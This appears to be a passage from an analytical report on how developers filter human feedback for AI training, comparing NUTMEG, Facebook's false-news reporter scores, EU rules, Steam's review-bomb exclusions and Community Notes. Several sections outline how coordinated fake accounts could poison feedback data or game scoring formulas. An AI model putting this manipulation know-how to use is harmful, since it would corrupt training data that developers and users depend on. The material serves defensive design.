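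How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But when the groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders), or 0.83 for groups defined by political party. The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views. Elle did not trace these patterns to particular training data, or test whether chatbots trained with the reward models acquire them. A developer who filters out raters with unusual politics may be removing the people whose opinions the reward model already predicts worst.

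Some opinions never enter preference data because no answer expresses them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers that reflected different values. For instance, one answer to a person coping with a loss might appeal to religious faith, while another might be secular. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included an answer that reflected traditional values.

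Standard training methods could not learn the missing preferences from such data, however carefully people rated it. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and training worked much better. The same change might make rater filters less harmful, because a religious user who dislikes all four answers has little reason to choose between them consistently, and their choices may be hard for a filter to distinguish from random ones.

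### A separate answer for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens designed NUTMEG to remove careless ratings without removing minority opinions. It works like MACE, but infers a separate true answer for each group of raters. The model describes how each rating comes about:

1. For each item, every group has its own true answer, and all possible answers are equally likely at the start.
2. When a rater judges an item, he or she answers properly with probability θ, the rater's competence.
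3. A rater who answers properly gives the true answer of his or her group.
4. Otherwise, the rater picks an answer according to a personal habit, as in MACE.

NUTMEG then estimates the most probable competences and group answers from the actual ratings. If the 80 raters and the 20 dissenters in the earlier example belong to different groups, it can infer that one group considers the ten disputed answers harmless and the other considers them harmful. All 100 people can then have a high competence. The lazy rater, who misses the five answers that both groups call harmful, should have a lower one.

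To test this, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of the 500 items they rated had two possible answers and received five ratings. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often raters answered at random, up to an average of 25%.

MACE, majority voting and three other methods recovered the majority's answers well, but got more of the minority's answers wrong as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of rater competence correlated with the raters' true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who used MACE on these data might therefore mistake disagreement between the groups for poor work by many raters.

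Small groups still need many more ratings per item. With five, NUTMEG recovered the answers of a group that made up 30% of the raters with 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% needed more than 15, because random assignment often misses small groups. If a tenth of the raters belong to a group, the chance that none of them is among the five people rating an item is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 15 ratings, it is still 21%. NUTMEG can fill such gaps using other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers, but the result is a guess about what the missing people would have said. On a live chatbot, where most answers have one rater, nearly every group would be missing from nearly every item.

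NUTMEG's results on real ratings were mixed. Ivey and colleagues took people's ratings of the politeness and offensiveness of texts, and grouped the raters by sex, age, race or education. They then trained models to predict each group's ratings and tested them on new raters. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on labels from MACE or majority voting, or on the unfiltered ratings. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference, perhaps because people within the same group disagreed about whether swearing or sarcasm was offensive. NUTMEG assumes that all members of a group who answer properly give the same answer, so an honest person who disagrees with their group can still look unreliable.

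NUTMEG is also vulnerable to people who lie about which group they belong to. Suppose 20 sincere raters belong to a small religious group, and a campaign registers 30 accounts that claim to belong to it. On the campaign's subject, the 30 accounts outnumber the real members and always agree with each other. NUTMEG would probably take their answer as the group's true answer and give the accounts high competence scores. The real members would appear careless. Because each person has a single competence score for all items, the real members' ratings on other subjects would also lose weight.

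The correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that NUTMEG can resist a campaign, because the simulated spammers answered at random and independently, and every rater's group label was correct. In a campaign, many raters give identical answers. MACE has a similar weakness, but a campaign must outnumber everyone else rating the item to exploit it. NUTMEG is vulnerable to a campaign that outnumbers just one group, so small minorities are the easiest to impersonate.

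A developer can reduce this risk with paid raters by checking their identities and recording their group membership before they learn the subject of the task. Keeping the groups separate also limits the damage, because a campaign inside one group cannot change NUTMEG's estimates for the others. But the developer still has to decide how much each group's answer should count when training a single chatbot. Under Coyne's authority model, for example, a group's weight might be set by its share of the population, so 30 extra accounts would not give it more influence.

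Ordinary users are harder to sort into groups. Few would want to tell a chatbot company their religion or politics, and the company would have to store that information securely. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group people by how they rate, but they did not test this. Users would not have to answer personal questions, but a campaign would no longer need to lie about its members' identities. If its accounts gave similar ratings often enough, the method could classify them as a group with a distinct opinion.

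## False reports: Facebook's hidden score and Europe's open rule

Most of the filters described so far compare raters with one another, so they have trouble telling an honest dissenter from a liar. Facebook could instead compare each user's reports of false news with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, who later examined some of the stories. It could then give more weight to people who had been right before.

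The Washington Post revealed Facebook's scoring practice in August 2018. Facebook did not tell people their scores. By contrast, the European Union has since adopted a rule on baseless reports that requires a platform to warn people before it stops handling their reports.

### How Facebook scored its users' reports

Facebook users could mark a post as false news through a menu at the top of it. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) explains that these reports were hard to interpret because people might report a post when they disagreed with it or disliked its publisher. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge, told the Washington Post that some people were "intentionally trying to target a particular publisher", as quoted in CJR's *Facebook has a trustworthiness score for you, but it's top secret* (2018).

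In the United States, Facebook used a classifier to choose posts for fact-checkers to review, so a report alone did not send a post to them. The classifier combined reports with other signals, such as comments from readers who did not believe the story and the record of the Page that had shared it, to estimate how likely a fact-checker would be to rate the post false. By June 2018, the fact-checkers worked for 25 independent organisations in 14 countries. When they rated a story false, Facebook showed it lower in people's feeds, which cut later views by more than 80% on average, according to Lyons (2018), in *Hard Questions*.

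Facebook scored the people who sent the reports. The score ran from zero to one and fell towards zero for anyone who repeatedly reported accurate stories as false, according to AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018). Lyons told the Post that if a fact-checker had confirmed someone's earlier report, Facebook "might weight that person's future false-news feedback more" than feedback from someone who reported stories indiscriminately (quoted in MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo*).

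Facebook did not publish a formula, but a simple one shows how such a score could work:

weight = (confirmed reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)

A person with no checked reports starts with a weight of 0.5. After ten checked reports, someone who was right about nine has a weight of 0.83, and someone who was right about one has a weight of 0.17. Five reports from people with the higher weight add up to about 4.2, more than the total of about 3.3 for twenty reports from people with the lower weight.

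A score like this measures accuracy, not motives. A loyal party member who reports only false stories about her own party has an agenda, but her reports gain weight because the stories are false. Facebook had no reason to want fewer reports from her.

Manipulators could still exploit such a formula. Fifty new accounts would carry as much weight as thirty people who had been right nine times out of ten. A manipulator could also report obvious hoaxes until an account had a high weight, then use it to report an accurate story as false. Its weight would fall only if a fact-checker examined that story.

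Fact-checkers would often never review a reported post. Lyons wrote that a single claim could take hours or days to review, and that there were too few fact-checking organisations to examine every potentially false claim. If they reviewed one reported post in a hundred, someone who had reported 20 posts would have an 82% chance of never receiving a verdict on any of them. People with low scores might also struggle to raise them, because their reports would do less to get a story checked, giving them fewer chances to be proved right.

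But a low score did little harm. Facebook told Gizmodo (*Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking*) that reports from many trusted users might move a post up the fact-checkers' queue, and that the score did little else. A fact-checker still decided whether the story was false. If an AI developer used such scores to weight feedback directly in training, there would be no later check, so a mistaken score would matter more.

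### What Facebook kept secret

Facebook disclosed the score's range and the role of fact-checks, but not the other criteria. According to The Next Web's *Facebook implements trust scoring for all users* (2018), Facebook withheld them so that untrustworthy people could not game the system.

In the rigging experiments on Chatbot Arena, attackers who knew what a test measured could evade it, which supports this reason for keeping some criteria secret. The comparison with fact-checks is harder to game, because the main way to earn a good score is to report stories that are false. Facebook therefore lost little by disclosing it. An exact formula would be more useful to manipulators, who could work out how many dishonest reports an account could make before its score fell too low.

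Because of this secrecy, outsiders also could not check what Facebook did with the score. Morris (2018), in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*, reported that the missing details worried some privacy experts. In CJR, the journalist Mathew Ingram asked whether a low score would affect how widely Facebook showed a person's own posts, and whether the company might share scores with banks or the government. Facebook denied having a general reputation score for its users, but users could not confirm this. Accounts differed even on who had a score. CJR reported that every user did, while Facebook told Gizmodo that it scored only people who had reported something as false news.

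A psychologist writing in The Conversation thought the score was a good idea but argued that keeping it secret might put people off reporting, while making it public might shame those who made mistakes. The psychologist proposed letting people see their own scores in private. This would help someone who keeps mistaking satire for false news, but it would also show a manipulator with fifty accounts which ones still counted. A company could reduce that risk by telling people how their checked reports turned out without revealing how much weight those reports carry.

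The risk of gaming does not justify hiding that a score exists. Manipulators gain little from learning that a company weighs its users' reports, while honest users learn that their own reports may count for less than other people's.

### Which AI feedback has an outside verdict

Facebook's method needs someone other than the raters to decide whether each report was right, which is possible for only some complaints about AI answers.

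| Complaint about an answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The medication dose is wrong | A pharmacist or official guidance |
| The code does not work | A test that runs the code |
| The quotation is invented | The original document |
| The explanation is too long | Only the user's own opinion |
| The answer is unfair to a senator | Probably nothing that both sides would accept |

A plain thumbs-down fits none of these rows, because it gives no reason. Someone who votes down an accurate answer may have found it rude or confusing, so the vote is not a false report. A developer would have to ask for a reason, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, and score people only on their complaints about accuracy. Many users would probably skip the question, leaving few verdicts for each person.

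A score based on the accuracy of a person's factual complaints is also a poor guide to the reliability of their other votes. For example, a user who is often wrong about medication doses still knows which explanations he finds clear.

Besides the score, a developer could copy Facebook's practice of using complaints only to choose what experts should examine, and then train the model on the experts' corrections. A campaign could waste the experts' time but could not change the model directly. Experts are expensive, but Meta's experience with BlenderBot 3 suggests that careful labels are worth paying for.

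The experts' verdicts would have to be fair as well as accurate. Lyons acknowledged that Facebook faced accusations of bias, and that people asked whether any group of fact-checkers could be widely seen as objective. If fact-checkers lean towards one side, reports from honest people on the other side will count for less each time those people disagree with a verdict.

### The score after 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The programme was due to close on 7 April, according to KTVU's *Meta to stop fact-checking in the US on April 7*. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* confirms that the company no longer works with American fact-checking organisations. Meta now uses Community Notes instead, which are short comments that appear on a post if contributors who usually disagree with each other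 find them helpful.

Meta does not appear to have announced what happened to the score. In the United States, it can no longer update the score in the way Lyons described, because it gets no new verdicts from fact-checkers, and there is no longer a queue of posts for the score to influence. In other countries, reports of "false information" still help Meta find posts for fact-checkers to review, according to its page *How fact-checking works*. The page does not mention scoring the people who send the reports, so it is unclear whether Meta still does so there.

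Meta may soon end fact-checking in more countries. In September 2026, it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and said it hoped they would remove the need for fact-checkers there, though it gave no timetable. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected to the plan, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checking. If the fact-checkers go, Meta will have to judge people's reports mainly by comparing them with other users' views, and will face the same difficulty with honest dissenters as the filters on safety datasets.

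### Europe's rule on unfounded notices

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to let people report illegal content. Under Article 23, a platform must suspend processing reports from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones, but only "for a reasonable period of time and after having issued a prior warning", as quoted in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*.

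Few notices are bad enough to count as manifestly unfounded. Under Recital 63, in the official text from the Council of the European Union, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is baseless "without any substantive analysis". Reporting a photograph of a birthday cake as terrorist propaganda would meet that definition. Reporting a harsh but lawful insult as illegal hate speech would not, because someone would have to think about the law to recognize the mistake.

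The platform must judge each case separately and consider at least:

- how many manifestly unfounded notices the person sent in a given period
- what share of all the person's notices they made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

The platform has to explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of what it takes into account. Under recital 64, the warning should include the reasons for a possible suspension and the ways to challenge it, and a national regulator oversees these decisions.

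Europe's rule is harsher than Facebook's score in one respect, because a suspended person's notices are ignored until the suspension ends, whereas Facebook could just give someone's reports less weight. But the rule affects only people whose reports are plainly absurd, and they can contest the decision. Facebook's score could reduce people's influence because of ordinary mistakes, without telling them.

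Article 23 applies to services that spread their users' content to the public, and to notices and complaints about that content. It does not govern model training. A thumbs-down on a private chatbot conversation is not such a notice or complaint, so developers who exclude a rater's votes have no duty under this article to warn anyone, though they can still use its test.

### A rater who votes down every answer on one topic

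Suppose a user votes down all 60 answers he receives about a senator over three months and gives ordinary votes on 340 answers about other subjects. The statistical test from Chatbot Arena, adapted to topics, would flag him easily. Article 23's test instead starts with how many of his votes are manifestly unfounded.

A vote without a reason can hardly be manifestly unfounded, because a layperson cannot know what the rater disliked. Even if he marked all 60 answers as inaccurate, most of those answers would be about the senator's record or policies, and checking them would take some research. Perhaps four of the answers give only plain facts, such as which state the senator represents. His votes on those four would be manifestly unfounded, but they make up only 1% of his 400 votes. The consequences are probably small too if many other people rate answers about the senator, though they could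 be larger for an obscure local official. His intention is unknown. Under this test, the developer should keep his votes.

The outcome would be different for a user who cast 200 votes and used 150 of them to mark correct names and dates as inaccurate. The developer would have to send her a warning with examples before excluding her. She might reply that she had misunderstood the button. Since most of the raters a filter flags may be innocent, a chance to reply would prevent many wrongful exclusions.

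Warnings also help manipulators, who learn which accounts the company has noticed and can open new ones. This matters most when one person runs many accounts. In that case, a developer has less need for Article 23's safeguards, because removing duplicate votes does not silence anyone's opinion. Similarly, recital 64 of the Act leaves platforms free to act against other kinds of misuse under their own terms and conditions.

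Time limits also need adapting. If a developer ignores a person's votes for three months and trains a new model during that time, those votes have no influence on that model, even though the suspension was temporary. The developer could store the votes and use them later if the person wins an appeal. It could also publish how many votes it left out, much as the game shop Steam discloses when it excludes reviews from a game's score.

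### When a voting record reveals political opinions

To apply any of these tests, the developer has to keep a record of each person's votes by topic. Keeping that record may be unlawful in the EU, where Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, among other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not a company's interest in clean training data.

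The EU Court of Justice interpreted this prohibition broadly in August 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the authorities would publish much of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers could deduce his sexual orientation from that name. The Court ruled that publishing data that can reveal sensitive information indirectly, by comparison or deduction, counts as processing sensitive data.

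In 2023, the Court applied similar reasoning to people's online behaviour in case C-252/21, which concerned Meta's data collection in Germany. It held that data about visits to websites and apps can be sensitive if they reveal, for example, a user's political opinions. The prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted to obtain it.

The reasoning in both cases fits ratings of chatbot answers well, though neither case concerned them. A single vote against an answer about a senator reveals little, but sixty in a row suggest an opinion of the senator, and a label such as "votes down favourable answers about this party" is almost an explicit record of a political opinion. The rule would still apply if the developer was looking for paid saboteurs, or if a saboteur's votes gave a false picture of his politics. Ivey and colleagues' idea of sorting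 users into groups by how they rate would carry the same risk if the groups reflected politics or religion.

Replacing names with pseudonyms would not remove the problem while the developer could still link the pseudonyms to accounts. Deleting that link would protect people better, but it would also make these tests impossible. The developer could ask for explicit consent to political profiling, which users probably don't give by pressing a feedback button to share a conversation. But anyone planning to manipulate the votes could refuse.

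Filters that do not depend on opinions are safer. A developer can look for accounts that share devices, or count at most ten votes from each account on any one topic, whichever way the person voted. With such a limit, the developer still has to process votes that may be sensitive, but does not have to profile anyone's politics.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exemption for AI development in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The exemption would cover sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found, unless this took disproportionate effort. The exemption would therefore be of little use to a developer who deliberately infers people's political opinions to filter their votes.

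### Reports of bias from US government staff

While EU law restricts what companies can infer about people's politics, the US government has asked its staff to report political bias in AI models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for federal agencies that buy language models. Russell Vought issued the memorandum on 11 December 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy. The memorandum requires models to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

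Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to create a process for their staff to report answers that violate either principle. When they invite companies to sell them a model, they must also ask how users can send the company feedback about such answers. A general email inbox is enough. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

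These channels have some advantages over a thumbs-down button. Their users are government employees, so an agency can check who they are and prevent one person from posing as fifty. Users can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Outside sources can settle a complaint that the model got a historical date wrong, but often not a complaint that its answer on immigration was not neutral. Vought does not explain how an agency or a company should decide whether such a complaint is justified.

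The memorandum gives companies a reason to take these reports seriously, though it doesn't require them to train their models on the reports either. It tells agencies to include the relevant requirements in their contracts, with terms that let them cancel if a company refuses to correct a violation. A company worried about losing a contract might change its model to satisfy whoever complains most often, so it would need to check whether many of the complaints came from a few determined people.

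## Steam's rule for off-topic review bombs

Facebook weighted each user's reports by that person's record. Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for PC games, responds to review campaigns by excluding every review of the game from a particular period, whoever wrote it. Valve doesn't need to keep records of anyone's opinions to do this, and shoppers can see on the game's page that reviews have been excluded.

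Steam's reviewers mark a game as recommended or not recommended and can explain why. Shoppers see a label based mainly on the share of positive reviews. *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026) gives the main thresholds as 80% for "Very Positive", 70% for "Mostly Positive" and 40% for "Mixed". Steam is less likely to feature a game that falls below 40%, according to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers. Anyone who has played a game on Steam can review it, but only reviews from accounts that bought it there count towards the score.

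Review bombing means flooding a product with negative reviews in a short time to lower its score. In early 2019, Chinese players did this to the Taiwanese horror game Devotion after finding an image that mocked President Xi Jinping, as GamesBeat reported.

Valve was at first reluctant to interfere. In a 2017 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Valve Responds To Steam 'Review Bombs' With New Histograms*, the company acknowledged that review bombers were using reviews for their intended purpose, "voicing their opinion as to why other people shouldn't buy the game". According to PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts*, Valve considered suspending reviews during a bomb but did not want to stop players discussing their complaint. It instead added a graph of positive and negative reviews over time so that shoppers could notice a sudden change and look into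 it.

### From an alert to a marked period

In March 2019, Valve decided to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam's review scores. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints the company's announcement. The process starts with software that checks every game for unusual review activity in close to real time and alerts a team at Valve, without identifying the cause. When Valve ran the software on Steam's entire history, only a small number of the unusual periods it found were off-topic review bombs, so timing alone is weak evidence of a campaign.

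The team reads reviews and community discussions to find out what happened. If it decides the reviews are off-topic, it marks the start and end of the period and tells the developer. Steam then leaves every review from that period out of the score. Valve says it does this because it cannot read them all to pick out the protesters.

Excluded reviews stay on the site, and the store page shows that the score omits some reviews. Users can tick a box in their settings to see scores that include them, which Valve suggests to anyone who disagrees with a decision to exclude them. Valve offers reviewers no warning or appeal of the kind that Europe's rule on unfounded notices requires.

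Valve used the rule on 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020), and the rule was still in Steamworks in May 2026. In August 2025, Valve also began showing separate scores by language for games with at least 2,000 public reviews and at least 200 in that language, according to PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing*. Valve said it did this because some groups have different experiences of a game, for instance because of a poor translation. Its post did not mention review bombs, but GamesRadar+'s *Valve makes major change to Steam user reviews* linked the change to a recent flood of negative reviews in Chinese for the game Wuchang: Fallen Feathers. Separate scores keep a campaign in one language from changing what other shoppers see by default, without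 excluding anyone, but they give the campaign more influence on the score shown to shoppers who use that language.

### Relevance instead of sincerity

Valve counts a review bomb as off-topic if it thinks the subject has no bearing on whether future buyers will enjoy the game. The rule applies even to sincere reviews, so Valve can exclude one from a player who is furious about something the developer said online. This resembles Coyne's evidence model, in that Valve wants testimony on one question and sets aside testimony on others.

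Valve says it had long debates about complaints over digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts how people copy and use a game, and over changes to the licence agreement that players must accept. It conceded that both issues matter to some players but classed them as off-topic. It reasoned that the "general" player cares less about them, so the score is more accurate without these complaints. It also believed that players who do care are often willing to research a game before buying it, and they can still read the excluded reviews.

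GameRevolution objected that a game's score would no longer reflect these problems. Some of them clearly affect enjoyment. For example, if a game must contact a server every time it starts, nobody can play it when the server is down. Buyers who have never heard of the problem also have no reason to look for reviews about it.

Valve's appeal to the general player is questionable too, because it judges whether a complaint is relevant by how many players care about it. An ordinary score already reflects that, since players who don't mind the copy protection can recommend the game. The best argument for Valve's decision is that most of them won't write a review because they have no particular reason to, while the players who object all write at once during a review bomb. The score then exaggerates how many people mind.

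A reader commenting on GamingOnLinux (2019) suggested as a compromise that Valve label each review bomb by subject, such as copy protection or politics, and let users choose which ones to include in the scores they see. Valve offers only one setting for all review bombs.

The current guidance for developers is more favourable to complaints of this kind. Steamworks describes reviews about a company's business practices as "valid feedback". According to the guidance, if a moderator finds a single review off-topic, Steam shows it less prominently but still counts it. A lone complaint about a licence agreement therefore affects the score unless it falls in a marked period, when Steam excludes it along with any thoughtful reviews of the game.

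Staff can't always tell from the wording whether a complaint is relevant. Ribeiro found 118 games with marked periods and, after checking them, analysed the reviews from 89. Of the negative reviews that topic-modelling software could sort by theme, about three quarters were accusations of fraud or demands for refunds, regardless of what had set off the campaign. In one review, a Russian player of Euro Truck Simulator 2 told the developer to stay out of politics and wished for a refund.

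### What leaving out a whole period does to a score

Suppose a game has 1,000 reviews, 820 of them positive, when its developer makes an unpopular political statement. Over the next two weeks, 900 people post negative reviews in protest and 100 post positive ones in the developer's defence. An update also makes the game crash during those two weeks. Another 400 people who know nothing about the statement review the game, and only 240 of them recommend it.

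| Reviews counted | Positive | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,160 | 2,400 | 48% |
| All except the protesters' | 1,160 | 1,500 | 77% |
| All except the protesters' and defenders' | 1,060 | 1,400 | 76% |
| None from the two weeks (Valve's rule) | 820 | 1,000 | 82% |

If Valve knew every reviewer's motive, it would count only the 400 ordinary reviews and get 76%, or "Mostly Positive". Its actual rule gives 82%, or "Very Positive". This is much closer to 76% than the 48% shoppers would see if Valve did nothing, but it hides that the game has got worse.

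Leaving out the whole period has the advantage of removing both sides of the argument. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) studied the review bombing of The Last of Us Part II and found that other users responded to the ideological ratings with grassroots "counter-bombing" to offset them. If a site removed only the attackers' ratings, the counter-bombing would push the score up.

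The Next Web's *Valve warns of collateral damage in campaign against Steam review bombs* (2019) predicted that the rule would exclude legitimate reviews, and Ribeiro's figures suggest that it has. Of the 292,916 reviews from the marked periods, 124,703, or 43%, were positive. The software could sort about half of these by theme, and about 91% of the sorted reviews discussed ordinary matters such as having fun or driving trucks. However, some players of Total War: Rome II used positive reviews to attack an update that had added more female generals. Still, many of the excluded reviews probably came from people who were only reviewing a game.

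These losses usually make little difference to a long-established game. If the game in the example had started with 20,000 reviews, counting the 400 ordinary ones would have lowered its score by only 0.4 points. Almost 88% of the episodes Ribeiro studied happened more than a year after the game's release, by which time many games have plenty of other reviews. In an extreme case, though, the marked period for Feed the Cups, when players protested about sexist remarks by the developer, contained nearly 60% of all the game's reviews.

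The rule's benefit may also be modest. Valve says on Steamworks that it has not seen a correlation between review bombs and what people buy.

Ribeiro's data support Valve's choice to exclude periods instead of people. About 260,000 users posted reviews in the marked periods, and only about 10% of them did so in more than one. They had played the game for a median of about 125 hours, compared with 100 for other reviewers. These figures include bystanders as well as protesters, so we can learn little from them about the protesters alone. But they show no sign of a core of repeat offenders like the trolls Meta hoped to find among BlenderBot's users, so a filter based on past behaviour would have little evidence to use.

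### Protest and praise

Valve first used the rule in April 2019, according to Game Developer's *Valve wasn't 'really sure what to do'*. Players had flooded the older Borderlands games with negative reviews because Borderlands 3 would be sold only on a rival shop, the Epic Games Store. Valve marked the period from 3 to 15 April for Borderlands 2. The case easily met Valve's test for off-topic reviews, since where a sequel is sold doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the earlier game.

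Later that month, after the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, the games company Ubisoft pledged €500,000 for the restoration. It also gave away Assassin's Creed Unity, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral, on its own shop for a week. Positive reviews of the game surged on Steam and raised its score from 59.7% to 61%.

Valve decided to leave these reviews in and explained why in a post that RPG Codex's *Positive "Review Bombs"* reproduces. The number of players had risen along with the number of reviews, as happens during a sale. Staff read a large sample and found that most looked like normal reviews from new or returning players. The surge also didn't fit Valve's definition of a review bomb, which required that reviewers aim to lower the score. Valve admitted that the definition might be wrong and said it was "not really sure what to do". PC Gamer's *Valve won't count Assassin's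 Creed Unity's 'reverse review bombing' against it* reports that many users called the company hypocritical.

The evidence about players and the content of the reviews is a fair reason for treating Unity differently from Borderlands. Valve's remaining argument is weaker. It said that excluding the reviews would lower the score by only 1.3 points and would not affect how prominently Steam showed the game, but the same is true of many negative campaigns that Valve did exclude. In 40% of the games Ribeiro studied, the marked period contained less than 1% of all the reviews the game had received by the time of the study, so excluding it could change the score at that point by about one point at most. Some of those campaigns would have had a larger effect when they happened, because the games had fewer reviews then.

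Valve does exclude some praise. Of the 118 marked games, 16 had mostly positive surges, which Ribeiro says were often linked to rewards or paid reviewing. But bought praise is manipulation, and many of the excluded protests were sincere, so these cases don't show that Valve would exclude sincere goodwill towards a company as readily as sincere anger.

Valve's record on relevance is also uneven. The largest marked period Ribeiro found, with about 100,000 reviews over 44 days, was for War Thunder in 2023. Players were angry about changes that made some items much harder to get without paying. Someone deciding whether to buy or play the game would surely want to know about that, so the protest seems on-topic by Valve's test. In seven other cases, Ribeiro could find no consistent off-topic complaint. Reviews of Tools Up!, for instance, mostly criticised the game itself, including its lack of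 multiplayer features. Four games had marked periods of more than three years, and one had only six reviews in total.

### What a chatbot company could copy

Ribeiro could find these apparent mistakes because Valve publicly marks the periods it excludes. A chatbot company could also publish the topic and dates of each exclusion, the number of votes it left out, and the reason. Outsiders could check less than they can on Steam, because the company could not publish the private conversations behind the votes. But users would at least know that some votes had not counted, something Facebook's users could not learn about their reports.

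A company could also divide the work between software and staff, as Valve does. Ribeiro trained a classifier to recognise 30-day windows that overlapped with the periods Valve had marked. The best version had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.67 out of 1. It would be useful for choosing what staff should investigate, but not for excluding votes automatically. A chatbot company's staff would have a harder job than Valve's, because most votes on chatbot responses come without a written explanation.

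Relevance would be a good test for some campaigns. If members of #Keep4o had voted down good GPT-5 answers to punish OpenAI for withdrawing the older model, their votes would have been about a business decision, not the answers. The retired nurse's votes on vaccines would be relevant because she objects to what the answers contain. But her votes could be excluded as off-topic if the developer followed Valve's reasoning on copy protection and asked what the general user cares about.

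A chatbot developer would find it harder than Steam does to decide which votes to leave out. Steam can exclude two weeks of reviews for one game, but a chatbot's topics overlap, and a vote on an answer about vaccine law might belong to two of them. Steam can also still use a game's older reviews. When a campaign begins on the same day as a news event, a chatbot developer who excludes that period may have no feedback on the event.

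Valve's checkbox has no equivalent in a trained model. A Steam score is a simple fraction, so the site can put the excluded reviews back whenever a user asks. Training a chatbot on votes changes a huge number of parameters together, and nobody can simply subtract one group's votes afterwards. To reverse a decision, the developer would have to retrain the model from an earlier saved version. Offering users a choice would mean running a separate model for each option. If users could decide separately on ten disputed exclusions, as the reader on GamingOnLinux wanted for reviews, the developer would need 1,024 models, one for each combination.

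A developer could instead train two reward models, one with the disputed votes and one without, and publish how differently they score answers on the topic. Meta's researchers made a similar comparison when they gave heart reactions different weights. Publishing the differences would show users what excluding the votes had changed, though they would still get whichever chatbot the company chose to release.

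Valve can count a suspicious wave of reviews while it investigates and correct the score later. A chatbot developer should instead keep suspicious votes out of training until it has finished investigating, because adding them to the next round of training is much easier than removing their influence from a finished model.

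## Community Notes: modelling viewpoint instead of removing it

Valve drops everyone's reviews from a disputed period because it cannot separate the protesters from other players. For Community Notes, its user-written comments on misleading posts, X (formerly Twitter) instead estimates which side each person usually takes and adjusts for it, so most partisan votes can stay in the data. Twitter began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta later adopted it too. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that participants must have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have followed the platform's rules.

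These contributors write notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, Twitter selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large enough group could therefore push through notes that flattered its own side. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that replaced this rule and remains the core of X's system.

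### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The model predicts each rating by adding up four parts:

rating = μ + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- Rater leniency is how much more or less generous one person is than average.
- Note helpfulness is the approval a note gets beyond what the other terms explain.
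- The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

Software adjusts all these numbers to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, while also penalising large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness, leniency and μ (0.15 times the square of the number) as for viewpoints (0.03 times the square). If a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the model therefore attributes the ratings mostly to that viewpoint and keeps the note's helpfulness low. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they would rather miss some good notes than publish bad ones.

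X publishes a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between -0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. A note with a clearly negative helpfulness score gets the status "not helpful". All other notes stay at "needs more ratings", and ordinary users never see them.

Suppose there are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. All the raters have average leniency, and μ is 0.17. Two notes each receive 20 ratings, all of them favourable. Ten of note A's ratings come from each camp, while all of note B's come from the first camp. With penalties on the scale that X uses, and the raters' own numbers held fixed, the model gives these results:

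| | Note A (both camps) | Note B (one camp) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings | 20 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Viewpoint | 0 | 0.77 |
| Published? | Yes | No |

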